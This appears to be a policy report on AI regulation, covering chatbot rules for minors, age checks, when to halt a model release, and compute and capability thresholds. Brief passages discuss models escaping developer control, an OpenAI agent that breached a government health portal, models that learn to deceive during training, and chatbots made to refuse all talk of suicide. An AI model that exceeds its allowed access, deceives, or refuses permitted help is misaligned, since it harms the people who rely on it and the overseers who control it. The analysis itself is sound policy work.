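Most of the rival bills would let children keep using chatbots. The table draws on Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) and News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

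| Bill | What it would do for minors | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act, which includes the SAFE BOTs Act | Require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and do not give a licensed professional's advice | Passed the House on June 29, 2026 |
| CHAT Act | Require age verification and some protections for minors | Introduced |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Set federal rules on safety, privacy and parental control | Introduced in June 2026 |
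| Bill by Senators Kim and Husted | Require parental safeguards and forbid romantic interactions or encouragement of self-harm | Introduced in July 2026 |
| People-First Chatbot Act | Forbid training on minors' conversations | Introduced |

The KIDS Act has advanced furthest but requires the least of chatbot companies. A Senate committee has advanced four other proposals, and several senators consider the House package "toothless," according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reports that the two chambers also disagree about whether social media companies should owe young users a duty of care. Because the House put its chatbot rules in the same package as its social media rules, that dispute could keep the chatbot rules from becoming law.

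### New York, Australia, China and the European Union

New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. It protects users of all ages but does not require anyone to keep children out. Operators must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and must regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. The law defines a companion more narrowly than California does. According to the California Legislature's analysis of AB 1064, a companion under New York's law has to remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a conversation about personal matters.

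In September 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, registered industry codes that cover companion chatbots. The codes took effect in March 2026. Services must keep sexual material and material encouraging suicide, self-harm or disordered eating away from children, and must check ages where the risk is high. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million. The trigger is the kind of content a service can produce, so the regulator can act without showing that any child has been harmed.

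China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025. The draft would have required a guardian's consent before a service offered emotional companionship to a minor, and a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It would also have required a security assessment once a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. A regulator can easily check this impact-based threshold, but the number of users indicates how many people a bad product could hurt, not whether the product is bad.

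Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, if it materially distorts their behavior and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A chatbot that met this test could not lawfully go on the market, though its provider could presumably comply by changing the product or keeping children out.

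The prohibition applies to AI systems, which are products, rather than to the models inside them. A violation would also be hard to prove, because a regulator would have to connect a chatbot's design to a distortion of children's behavior and then to significant harm, and existing studies have not established that connection. The phrase "reasonably likely" makes the regulator's task easier, since it would not have to wait for an injury.

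### Italy's order against Replika

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the American company Luka to stop processing Italian users' data in its companion chatbot, Replika. A personalized companion cannot work without its users' data, so the order effectively removed Replika from the Italian market for adults as well as children. The order is the nearest precedent for withdrawing a chatbot over risks to minors.

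The Garante relied on press reports and on tests of the app. Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender but did not check their age, and it did not block users who said they were minors. Some of its replies were sexual or otherwise unsuitable for children. The authority also faulted Luka's legal justification for using personal data, since Italian minors cannot enter into the kind of contract the company relied on. The Garante did not have to show that Replika had injured a child.

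The Garante conditionally suspended the order in June 2023. Luka had to put an age gate on its registration pages, stop rejected users from immediately trying again with a different birth date, rewrite its privacy notice and let users report unsuitable content. It also had to plan a system for recognizing minors from their language. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million and found that its age checks were still deficient.

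The Garante acted quickly on simple evidence, and it could reverse its decision. But it was enforcing data protection law, so Luka could get the order lifted by improving its paperwork and age gate, without showing that long conversations with Replika were safe. The order also worked only because Luka hosted the service.

Adults were also affected. In the same month, Luka removed erotic roleplay for users worldwide, and many of them described the change as losing a partner. It is unclear how much the Italian order influenced that decision, but the users' reaction suggests that abruptly withdrawing or changing a companion chatbot can itself cause distress. A regulator who believes that children depend heavily on a chatbot should therefore consider withdrawing it gradually.

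### How a service checks age

Any restriction that applies only to minors depends on age assurance, the general term for methods of finding out a user's age. A service can start with the least intrusive method and ask for more information only when the result is doubtful.

| Method | How it works | Main source of error | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The user enters a birth date | Children can lie | Very little |
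| Device signal | A phone or app store passes on an age range set up earlier | A child may use an adult's device or account | An age range |
| Estimation from behavior | Software guesses age from conversations and account activity | Adults may write like teenagers, and new accounts provide little data | Analysis of private conversations |
| Estimation from a face | Software guesses age from a selfie | People near 18 are hard to tell apart | A facial image |
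| Document check | The user photographs an identity document, often with a selfie | Children can borrow documents, and some adults have none | Name, birth date and often a facial image |

Facial age estimation is least reliable for people near the legal age cutoff, where accuracy matters most for enforcing the law. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs in 2024, the lowest average error on one set of visa photos was about three years, and error rates were almost always higher for women's faces. An error that large can easily make a 17-year-old appear to be 20. Services can compensate by admitting only users who look 25 or older, but then most people aged 18 to 24 have to show a document.

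Suppose, for illustration, that a service has a million users, 10% of them minors, and that its age check wrongly passes 5% of minors and wrongly stops 10% of adults. The check would let 5,000 minors through and stop 95,000 minors and 90,000 adults. Nearly half the people it stopped would be adults, who would have to prove their age or lose access.

Users who prove their age with identity documents risk having those documents leaked. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that hackers who had breached one of its contractors might have obtained photos of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted in disputes about their age. A similar leak from a companion service could be worse, because it might connect a person's legal name with intimate conversations.

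In the United States, Adam's Law requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Operators that check ages rely first on the age range from the user's device or app store, which under California law comes from a birth date that someone typed in at setup. The U.S. Senate's revised GUARD Act would not accept a typed birth date alone. It would accept a device's age information if it came from a verified identity document, and it would freeze existing companion accounts until their owners proved that they were adults.

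California's approach collects less data but lets more children pass as adults. This matters especially if a company avoids most requirements of Adam's Law by barring minors. A 14-year-old whose phone is registered to an adult would then use the adult product, without the time limits or other protections designed for children.

### The companies' own age limits

Some companies have restricted minors' use of chatbots without a law requiring it. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, after limiting their daily use. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns for regulating technology companies, cited this in arguing for the GUARD Act. Meta announced in January 2026 that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters. These decisions show that companies can restrict companion chatbots without shutting down their other products.

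They do not show that the restrictions keep children out. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behavior, and adults it mistakes for minors can verify their age. But the system failed to identify the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers as minors when they claimed to be 13. If one company excludes teenagers effectively, some of them will probably move to the many services that do not ask users' ages.

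### A bar until safety is shown, or access with safeguards

Child-safety groups want companies to show that a companion chatbot is safe before offering it to children. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) made this case after the veto of AB 1064, which the group had sponsored. More than 400 parents wrote to the Senate committee to support the GUARD Act, according to Tech Oversight, and the mothers in the Garcia and Raine cases attended the vote. The groups' argument has a sound basis, because companies hold the conversations and can run the experiments. If the law waits for outsiders to prove harm, companies have little reason to investigate it themselves.

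Opponents reply that bans take away useful tools along with dangerous ones. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues for parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms, and considers age verification and blanket bans ineffective ideas borrowed from social media policy. Ambrose works for a think tank partly funded by technology companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group that often opposes those companies, has a related objection to another federal bill, the CHATBOT Act. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) criticizes the bill for imposing a single approach to parenting.

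Some companies want safeguards for children in general but exemptions for their own products. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that Google has helped write state bills while seeking loopholes, and that technology companies have tried to exempt some of their key products. Exempting products by type is risky because one of the best-known lawsuits centers on ChatGPT, a general assistant.

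The argument that a ban would take away help is strong for general assistants, because many distressed teenagers may not get that advice from anyone else. It is much weaker for companion services, which seldom answered test users appropriately. A teenager who lost companion services but kept a general assistant would probably lose little good advice, but might lose a source of company.

The evidence therefore supports stricter access rules for companions than for assistants, but only if the legal definition of a companion excludes assistants. A definition based on whether a chatbot can meet social needs or respond to emotional disclosures covers both. New York's definition separates them better because it covers only chatbots that ask about emotions unprompted, although a company could avoid it by removing that feature.

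## When a harm justifies stopping a release

Most people who use a new AI model would never hurt anyone with it, so a government that stops a release takes something away from many harmless users in order to protect others. To justify that, it needs something close to five premises:

1. The harm is grave enough to justify restricting people who would not cause it.
2. Releasing the model would materially contribute to the harm.
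3. Once the model is out, nobody could correct the mistake in time.
4. Milder measures would not prevent the harm.
5. The benefits that people lose by waiting do not outweigh the harm that the limit prevents.

All five premises are matters of degree, and a strong one can make up for a weak one. If the possible harm is an epidemic, even a small chance that the model would contribute may be enough to justify stopping the release. When a premise fails, a milder or later response may still make sense.

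### How grave the harm must be

An epidemic and the death of a child are both grave enough for a government to consider stopping a release. People disagree more about whether a government may act before such a harm has happened. In *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), an interview with the former Microsoft executive, Sinofsky argues that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they fully understand it. He is right to worry, because someone can imagine a disaster for almost any new technology, and the gravity of a harm can't justify a limit by itself. But governments that wait until they fully understand the danger might not act until after the first attack.

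Other critics think the legal threshold is too high. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that some said Anthropic's draft bill, with its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, would let technology companies "dictate acceptable body counts." The criticism is unfair if the number only decides when the government may use an emergency power, because killing 40 people would still be a crime. It would be reasonable if no other law covered smaller harms.

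It also matters whether the victims accepted the risk. People who die in an epidemic could not have protected themselves by avoiding the model. A companion chatbot mostly harms its own users, and governments usually let adults take risks with their own health. The law does not treat children's consent as enough, which is a reason to keep a risky product away from children but not from adults.

### What the release adds

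The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in AI startups and has published some of the most detailed arguments against regulating models. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, it argues that AI "does not create net-new incremental risk" because it helps both attackers and defenders.

The firm makes this claim about cyberattacks, but it does not follow even there. If AI helps both sides find the same flaw, defenders must repair every affected computer, while an attacker needs only one left unrepaired. The imbalance is worse in biology, because a pathogen can spread around the world in weeks and a new vaccine takes months at best. In the same document, a16z suggests that a federal office test models for help with biological and other weapons, so it does not consider the question settled.

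*How Should AI Be Regulated?*, from a16z, argues that lawmakers should not regulate model development until AI's marginal risks are better understood. This argument would be more persuasive if that understanding were likely to develop without regulation. Developers control access to their unreleased models, so outsiders may not be able to measure the risks until a law gives them access.

The evidence that AI models make biological misuse easier is mixed. A laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, but newer models seem to help people who already have some training. Because the harm is so grave, this evidence may justify a temporary limit on releasing a model that does unusually well in tests, but it is weak support for a permanent limit.

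Harm to minors is a weaker reason to stop the release of a model than the release of a product. A companion app can run well on a two-year-old model, so withholding the newest one would barely reduce the harm. It might even increase the harm by leaving teenagers talking to a worse model. In Transluce's tests, the newest models reinforced delusions and mania much less often than older ones did.

### What nobody can undo

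Death is irreversible whether a pathogen or a chatbot contributed to it, but the two harms differ in whether anyone can prevent further deaths after the first. The operator of a chatbot can change its instructions overnight or shut it down, as Luka had to do in Italy. By the time doctors notice an epidemic, withdrawing the model that helped start it would not stop the infection from spreading. The provider of a hosted model might catch an attacker during the planning, but correcting the release after that point would not help.

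One objection to this premise is that nobody can contain the capability for long. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which each increase in scale brings a smaller improvement, so cheaper models gradually catch up with the largest. If that is right, almost everyone may eventually have access to frontier capabilities, even with limits on the total computation developers use.

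A limit on release would then only postpone the danger, which is still useful if governments use the time to stockpile vaccines, screen orders for synthetic DNA or repair software. But if an ability would spread within three years anyway, a block prevents at most three years of risk, and less if nobody uses the time. This is a good reason for orders to expire, as they would under the FRONTIER Act, unless the government can show what another extension would achieve.

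### Regulating uses instead of models

Many investors and some researchers say that the law should punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate models. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for a16z, Perault (2025) compares a model to a hammer. The law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but has no special rules on how to make one. He adds that lawmakers did not regulate the basic protocols of the internet, and that rules on building models would favor large companies, which can afford more lawyers than startups.

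The law restricts some tools because of what they could do. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the government before keeping certain dangerous pathogens, even if its staff have good intentions. A general-purpose model is like a hammer in most of its uses but could be more like a restricted pathogen in a few. Perault's objection about startups is easier to answer because a scope rule can exempt small developers, though it would then miss a small developer with a dangerous model.

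Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, compares models to people in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026). Everyone is capable of crime, he writes, but "we don't imprison everyone as a precaution." He also argues that testers cannot anticipate every task, tool and setting a model will encounter, including tools that don't exist yet. He would keep testing before release as a baseline but put most of the effort into independent monitoring afterward.

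The comparison with people is misleading for biological misuse because the law has to deter the attacker. Mass murder is already illegal everywhere, and also banning the use of AI for it would not deter someone prepared to commit it. Stoica's argument about testing is better, but it shows only that a model can pass its tests and still be dangerous. If a model reliably guided testers through making a virus, uncertainty about its other uses would not make it safer.

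Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make two further objections to regulating how AI is used. First, some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive, arise during training, and the model's users can neither detect nor fix them. Second, rules on use can burden far more people than rules on developers do. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could affect someone's access to jobs, loans and other services. Read literally, it might have required an employer to write these documents just to advertise a job on social media.

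Ball and Ramakrishnan, however, would regulate large developers as organizations rather than set triggers for models, because they think AI safety often depends on the systems and company processes around a model. That approach covers things a model test would miss, such as poor security, but it leaves open what should happen when a particular model is about to give dangerous help to the public.

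The case for regulating uses is much stronger for harm to minors. The product causes most of the harm, so regulating the product can prevent it and leave the model available to everyone else. Even a16z supports such rules. Its roadmap would bar children under 13 from AI services without a parent's consent, let parents of teenagers control settings and hours of use, and require a protocol for users who mention suicide. a16z opposes a blanket ban on minors using AI services.

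Sometimes it is still more efficient to fix the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that preventing a model from generating prohibited content is more reliable than asking every company that builds on it to add the same safeguard. If a model often missed signs of suicidal intent, its developer could fix the problem for hundreds of apps by improving the model's training once. This supports requiring the developer to fix the model, and delaying the release only if the developer refuses.

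*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) says that a rule is likely to work better the more precisely lawmakers identify the harm and who is best placed to prevent it. The developer is usually best placed to prevent a model from giving dangerous biological help, while the company running the app is best placed to prevent harm from a romantic chatbot open to 13-year-olds.

### Suing afterward

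Another milder measure is liability, which makes whoever caused the harm pay for it afterward. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* argues that audits and impact assessments are a weak substitute for enforcing the law against people who do harm. This view is sensible for fraud, where victims can identify what they lost and the wrongdoer may be able to repay it.

Liability is a poor way to prevent an epidemic, because no company could pay for the damage. Suppose that releasing a model brings a one-in-1,000 chance of an epidemic that causes $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. A developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected liability is at most $50 million, or 5% of the expected damage. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore give it much too little reason to be careful.

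The firm's other proposals would weaken that threat further. It suggests that lawmakers consider capping damages. With a cap of $1 billion, the developer's expected liability in this example would fall to $1 million. The firm also wants each defendant to pay only for its own share of the fault. Finally, it proposes a presumption that users, rather than developers, are liable for what they prompt a model to produce, unless the developer is clearly at fault, but after a biological attack the user might be dead, in prison or unable to pay.

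Liability can also make companies too cautious about common harms. Leicht points out in *AI Is Not A Product* that a company can't escape a claim by showing that its system helped enough other people. If a chatbot talked a hundred teenagers out of suicide and encouraged one, the company couldn't use the hundred as a defense in a lawsuit over that one. It might respond by making the chatbot refuse to discuss suicide with anyone.

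Liability is still more useful for harm to minors than for biological misuse. The family knows who was hurt, records of the conversations may survive, and a large company can pay, although Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that a smaller one may be unable to. The presumption that users are responsible would make little sense when the user is the injured child, and a16z accepts that children may need special liability rules. The SAFE AI Act would combine liability with a power to block releases. According to Hashim and colleagues, developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

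### What a delay costs

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, takes seriously the objection that frontier AI is too important to economic growth to be put under onerous rules. It also suggests that users may receive most of the economic value, because competition keeps prices down. If so, most of the loss from a delay would fall on the public rather than on the developer, and regulators could not dismiss it as a company's lost profit.

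The most serious downside of delaying a release is lost medical progress. Suppose a model would save 10,000 lives a year by speeding up research, and a 45-day delay would push all of this benefit back by 45 days. About 1,200 people would die as a result. If the danger were an epidemic that would kill a million people, the delay would have to reduce the chance of that epidemic by about one in 800 to prevent as many deaths as it caused. The delay could do this only if someone used the 45 days to make the model safer or the public better prepared.

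Nobody can estimate these numbers well, but regulators don't need them to reduce the harm from a delay. If vetted laboratories kept access to the model and preserved 90% of the medical benefit, the delay would lead to about 120 deaths, and lowering the risk by one in 8,000 would be enough to justify it. Limiting access is often better than removing the knowledge from the model, because a vaccine researcher may need the same virology as an attacker. Curl and Rozenshtein argue more generally that restricting a technology's offensive abilities can also weaken its beneficial ones.

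Delay may also help foreign competitors. Stoica warns that if regulation significantly slows American innovation while other countries move faster, leadership will shift abroad and AI will be no safer globally. Policymakers who make this argument usually have China in mind.

How much a developer loses depends on what the government restricts and for how long. Anthropic chose to delay its next model by six weeks, so it presumably did not expect a pause of that length to ruin its position. Under a limit on public release, the developer can still continue its research and serve vetted customers, including the government. It would lose revenue that could have paid for its next model, and it would lose much more if an order also stopped training or internal use, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act allows.

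The competition objection is most convincing when a foreign rival already offers the same dangerous ability to everyone. Blocking the American model would then prevent little harm, and its developer would lose customers. If no rival offers the ability, the American release would itself create the danger. Regulators can check whether a rival does, so the objection supports comparing a model with what is already available, but it doesn't rule out limits.

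Competition matters much less for harm to minors, since the United States would lose no strategic advantage if companies had to keep 14-year-olds off romantic chatbots. But withholding an entire model to protect minors would also keep it from every adult, and minors could still use older models. The fifth premise therefore fails for blocking a model's release, though it may hold for an age limit on a companion app.

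### Sixty deaths at once or one at a time

Suppose a terrorist uses a model to help make a pathogen and kills 60 people, and a chatbot with 20 million teenage users contributes to 60 suicides over a year. Only the attack meets the American definition of catastrophic risk, because the definition requires a single incident. There are some good reasons to treat the two cases differently.

The attack would be much easier to detect than suicides caused by the chatbot. If one teenager in 10,000 died by suicide each year, 2,000 of the chatbot's users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect. Chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 45 from year to year, so 60 more deaths caused by the chatbot could easily go unnoticed. The regulator would have to look for them in conversations and individual cases.

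When deaths are scattered, the company also has time to act. If it recognized the problem after the tenth suicide and fixed it, it could prevent the other 50. An attack that killed 60 people might have killed 60,000 if the attacker had used a different pathogen or been luckier. But the number of deaths from a chatbot grows roughly with its use and is unlikely to jump a thousandfold in a week.

These are reasons to act before release when the risk is an attack, and to rely more on evidence from actual use when the risk comes from a chatbot. They do not show that 60 separate deaths matter less, and laws on other dangerous products are not based on that assumption.

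- **Drugs.** The US health secretary can immediately suspend approval of a drug that poses an imminent hazard. The regulation on this power tells officials to consider how many injuries they expect and how severe these would be, and it does not require them to wait for the injuries to happen. In 1977 the secretary used the power against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal buildup of lactic acid. Its victims were individual patients who had no connection with one another.
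- **Vehicles.** A manufacturer must recall cars with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and the law sets no minimum number of deaths. Exploding airbags made by the Japanese company Takata killed at least 28 people in the United States, in separate crashes over more than a decade. The resulting recall covered about 67 million airbags.
- **Other consumer products.** To decide whether a defect is a substantial hazard, American law considers the pattern of the defect, the number of products sold and the severity of the risk. Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million Rock 'n Play infant sleepers in 2019, after reports of more than 30 deaths over ten years.

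None of these cases would satisfy a single-incident test. But the vehicle and product cases involved a particular defect, and the law does not treat every death involving a product as evidence of a defect. Tens of thousands of Americans die on the roads each year, but those deaths are not treated as grounds for recalling all cars. A comparable defect in a chatbot would be a specific failure, such as discouraging a suicidal child from talking to a parent. The operator would have to correct the failure or, if it could not, withdraw the chatbot from children.

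Drug law is a less suitable model in one respect. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a manufacturer's later actions do not usually make a pill already on sale more dangerous, whereas a bank's mistake can make a safe financial product risky overnight. New instructions can change a chatbot just as quickly, so approving it once would not be enough.

The single-incident test is therefore defensible in a law about catastrophes if a second law deals with accumulated harm. If that second law counted deaths, legislators would have to choose between a total and a rate. The two hypothetical services below show why the choice matters.

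| | Large service | Small service |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 million | 100,000 |
| Deaths in a year to which the chatbot contributed | 60 | 5 |
| Deaths per million users | 3 | 50 |
| Above a total of 50 deaths? | Yes | No |
| Above a rate of 10 per million? | No | Yes |

A limit on total deaths would cover the large service but not the small one, even though each user of the small service faces almost 17 times the risk. A limit on the death rate would cover only the small service, leaving out most of the deaths. Product-safety law avoids this problem by considering both the number of products and the severity of the risk, but that makes its decisions harder to predict. Chance might also explain some of the five deaths at the small service, so a regulator should examine what the chatbot said before relying on the rate.

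### Cyberattacks and escaped models

Large cyberattacks fall somewhere between biological misuse and harm to minors. They can hurt people who never used the model, and an attack on hospitals or a power grid could easily be grave enough to justify stopping a release. But defenders can repair software, and they can use the same model to find the flaws. The argument that AI helps both sides is strongest here, because a complete block would take the model away from defenders while attackers looked for another one.

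The five premises therefore support giving defenders the model before the public, as Anthropic did with its Mythos models. The right delay depends on how long repairs take. Patching a browser may take days, but replacing an encryption method can take years. Hashim and colleagues report that the National Security Agency has urged immediate upgrades to cryptographic standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a model could break encryption that banks and hospitals still used, a delay of a few weeks would be too short.

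A model that escapes its developer's control could also do grave and irreversible damage, but the second premise is a problem here because the model can be dangerous without being released. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the breach, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organizations complained that companies had not been fully open about such incidents with unreleased models. They asked for more examination of models before both internal use and release.

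Limiting a model's release would somewhat reduce the danger of losing control of it, since fewer people could give it tasks and access to other computers. But the model would still run inside the developer's company, possibly with access to the systems that train its successors. A trigger for loss of control would have to apply earlier, when the developer first connects the model to the company's network or the internet.

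## Compute, capability and risk thresholds, and how to measure them

Lawmakers can let judges interpret words like "serious" and "imminent", or they can set a measurable threshold. For AI models, there are three main kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used in training. A capability threshold is a level of performance in tests, such as how often a model helps a novice complete a laboratory procedure. A risk threshold is an amount of expected harm, such as a number of deaths per year.

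A good measure tracks the danger closely, lets outsiders check the result, and makes it hard for a developer to get under the threshold without making the model safer. The table compares compute, capability and risk thresholds on these points. It also includes a company's revenue and spending, which laws use only to set their scope.

| Measure | Does it track danger? | Can outsiders check it? | How could a developer game it? |
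|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and less each year | Yes, with access to computing records | Train a small model on a larger one's answers |
| Capability | Fairly well, if the test resembles the harmful task | Yes, if they can run the same test | Train for the test, or rerun it until the model passes |
| Risk | Directly, in principle | Hardly, because most inputs are estimates | Choose favorable assumptions |
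| Revenue or spending | Barely | Easily, from audited accounts | Move the work to a separate company |

The measures that track danger best are also the hardest to check. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, therefore recommended using them in sequence. A developer would first decide how much risk is too much, then work out which capabilities would create that much risk, and base its decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities. They thought risk estimates were still too unreliable to base release decisions on directly.

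### What the compute lines measure

A common rule of thumb is that pretraining, the first stage of training, takes six operations per weight in use for each token (word fragment) in the training data. By this rule, a model that uses 500 billion weights and is trained on 33 trillion tokens needs about 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

The American threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, and the European Union's is a tenth of that, 10<sup>25</sup>. Officials chose both numbers in 2023 to cover the largest models of the time or the generation after them. Neither is a point at which researchers found that models become dangerous. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, but the provider can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

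Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The count includes the training that follows pretraining, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's strongest models could still be above 10<sup>26</sup>. A rule that applies only to models above that threshold would still miss many that are close to the best available.

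The gap will grow as training becomes more efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. If that continues, matching the capability of a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> in one year and about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two, which is below even the European threshold.

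Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 lowering the US compute threshold for large developers to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on remarks by its co-founder Sam McCandlish. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. If progress continues at sixfold a year, though, this tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of it.

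David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs is about 100 times below leading models and would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Kaplan's disclosure a few days later weakens the first point, because if many leading Claude models used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs, the proposed threshold is less than ten times below them.

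The stronger objection is that a fixed compute threshold will cover more companies over time. Sacks warned in October that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Computing keeps getting cheaper, so more companies will be able to afford a training run of any given size. A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of harmless models. It also misses a growing number of capable ones.

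Lowering the compute threshold each year to follow a fixed level of capability would fix only the second problem. After four years of sixfold cuts, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would fall to about 8 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Eight processors that each perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a day could reach that total in about 100 days, so the law would apply to small university laboratories. A compute threshold can't follow both the frontier and a fixed danger, such as help with a known pathogen, for long.

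### Checking the number, and adding revenue

Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. A regulator would therefore need the company's records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job so that auditors could verify how much compute goes to research and how much to serving customers. They argue that basic logs would be too easy to manipulate, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. That error would matter little because the two legal thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

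A developer can also follow a compute rule but defeat its purpose by training a large model, keeping it inside the company, and using its answers to train a much smaller one for release. The small model might inherit much of the large one's ability even though its own training used far less compute than the threshold. A rule that counted the compute used to produce those answers would be harder to evade, but it could also apply to an outsider who had merely collected a public chatbot's replies for training.

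Revenue and spending tests instead measure whether a company can afford to comply, which would address much of Sacks's concern about startups. But a laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors before it sells anything, so a revenue test alone could exempt a rich company with a very capable model. A spending test would cover such a company. Lawmakers would also need to count affiliated companies together, or a developer could put its research in a subsidiary with no revenue.

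### A measure of prediction

OpenAI has proposed measuring pretraining by the loss it achieves instead of the computation it uses. Pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5. He suggested that developers adopt common limits on loss and wait at each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to continue.

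This would capture some of the efficiency gains that compute thresholds miss. However, it covers only pretraining, and companies' scores are hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently and use different data (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart, so a limit that allowed GPT-4 would also have allowed GPT-5.2.

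Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capability tests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The higher scores came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

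Loss is a reasonable addition to a scope rule because a developer can calculate it before later training begins. But it is a bad trigger for limiting a release because it does not distinguish a model that refuses to discuss pathogens from one that was trained to design them.

### Capability tests

A capability threshold is based on a particular way of causing harm. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the example of an uplift trial in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack. A quicker method is to question the model directly. Anterola and colleagues accept a test as the basis for a threshold only if it closely resembles the dangerous task, outsiders have validated it, and models do not already score near its maximum.

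A test is saturated when models score too close to the maximum for their scores to distinguish them. This has happened to a set of long-form questions on biological threats that OpenAI used, and the top score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, is about 93%. A threshold can also become useless before the test is saturated. Leading models already beat human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a threshold of "better than an expert" no longer distinguishes between them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in a November 2026 METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities involved in AI research are getting harder to measure.

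A statute that names a test must also specify its settings, because they can change the score. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can exploit real software flaws, the best published result on the full set of 1,507 tasks was about 20%. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset in OpenAI's own setup. The models, tasks and software all differed, so these figures don't show how much progress took place. If a law specified only "50% on CyberGym," a developer could pick the version it was likely to pass.

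Test results also depend on how much computation the model is allowed to use. In one test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign that the gains were leveling off. An attacker who can pay for more computation than the testers allowed might therefore succeed with a model that failed every official trial.

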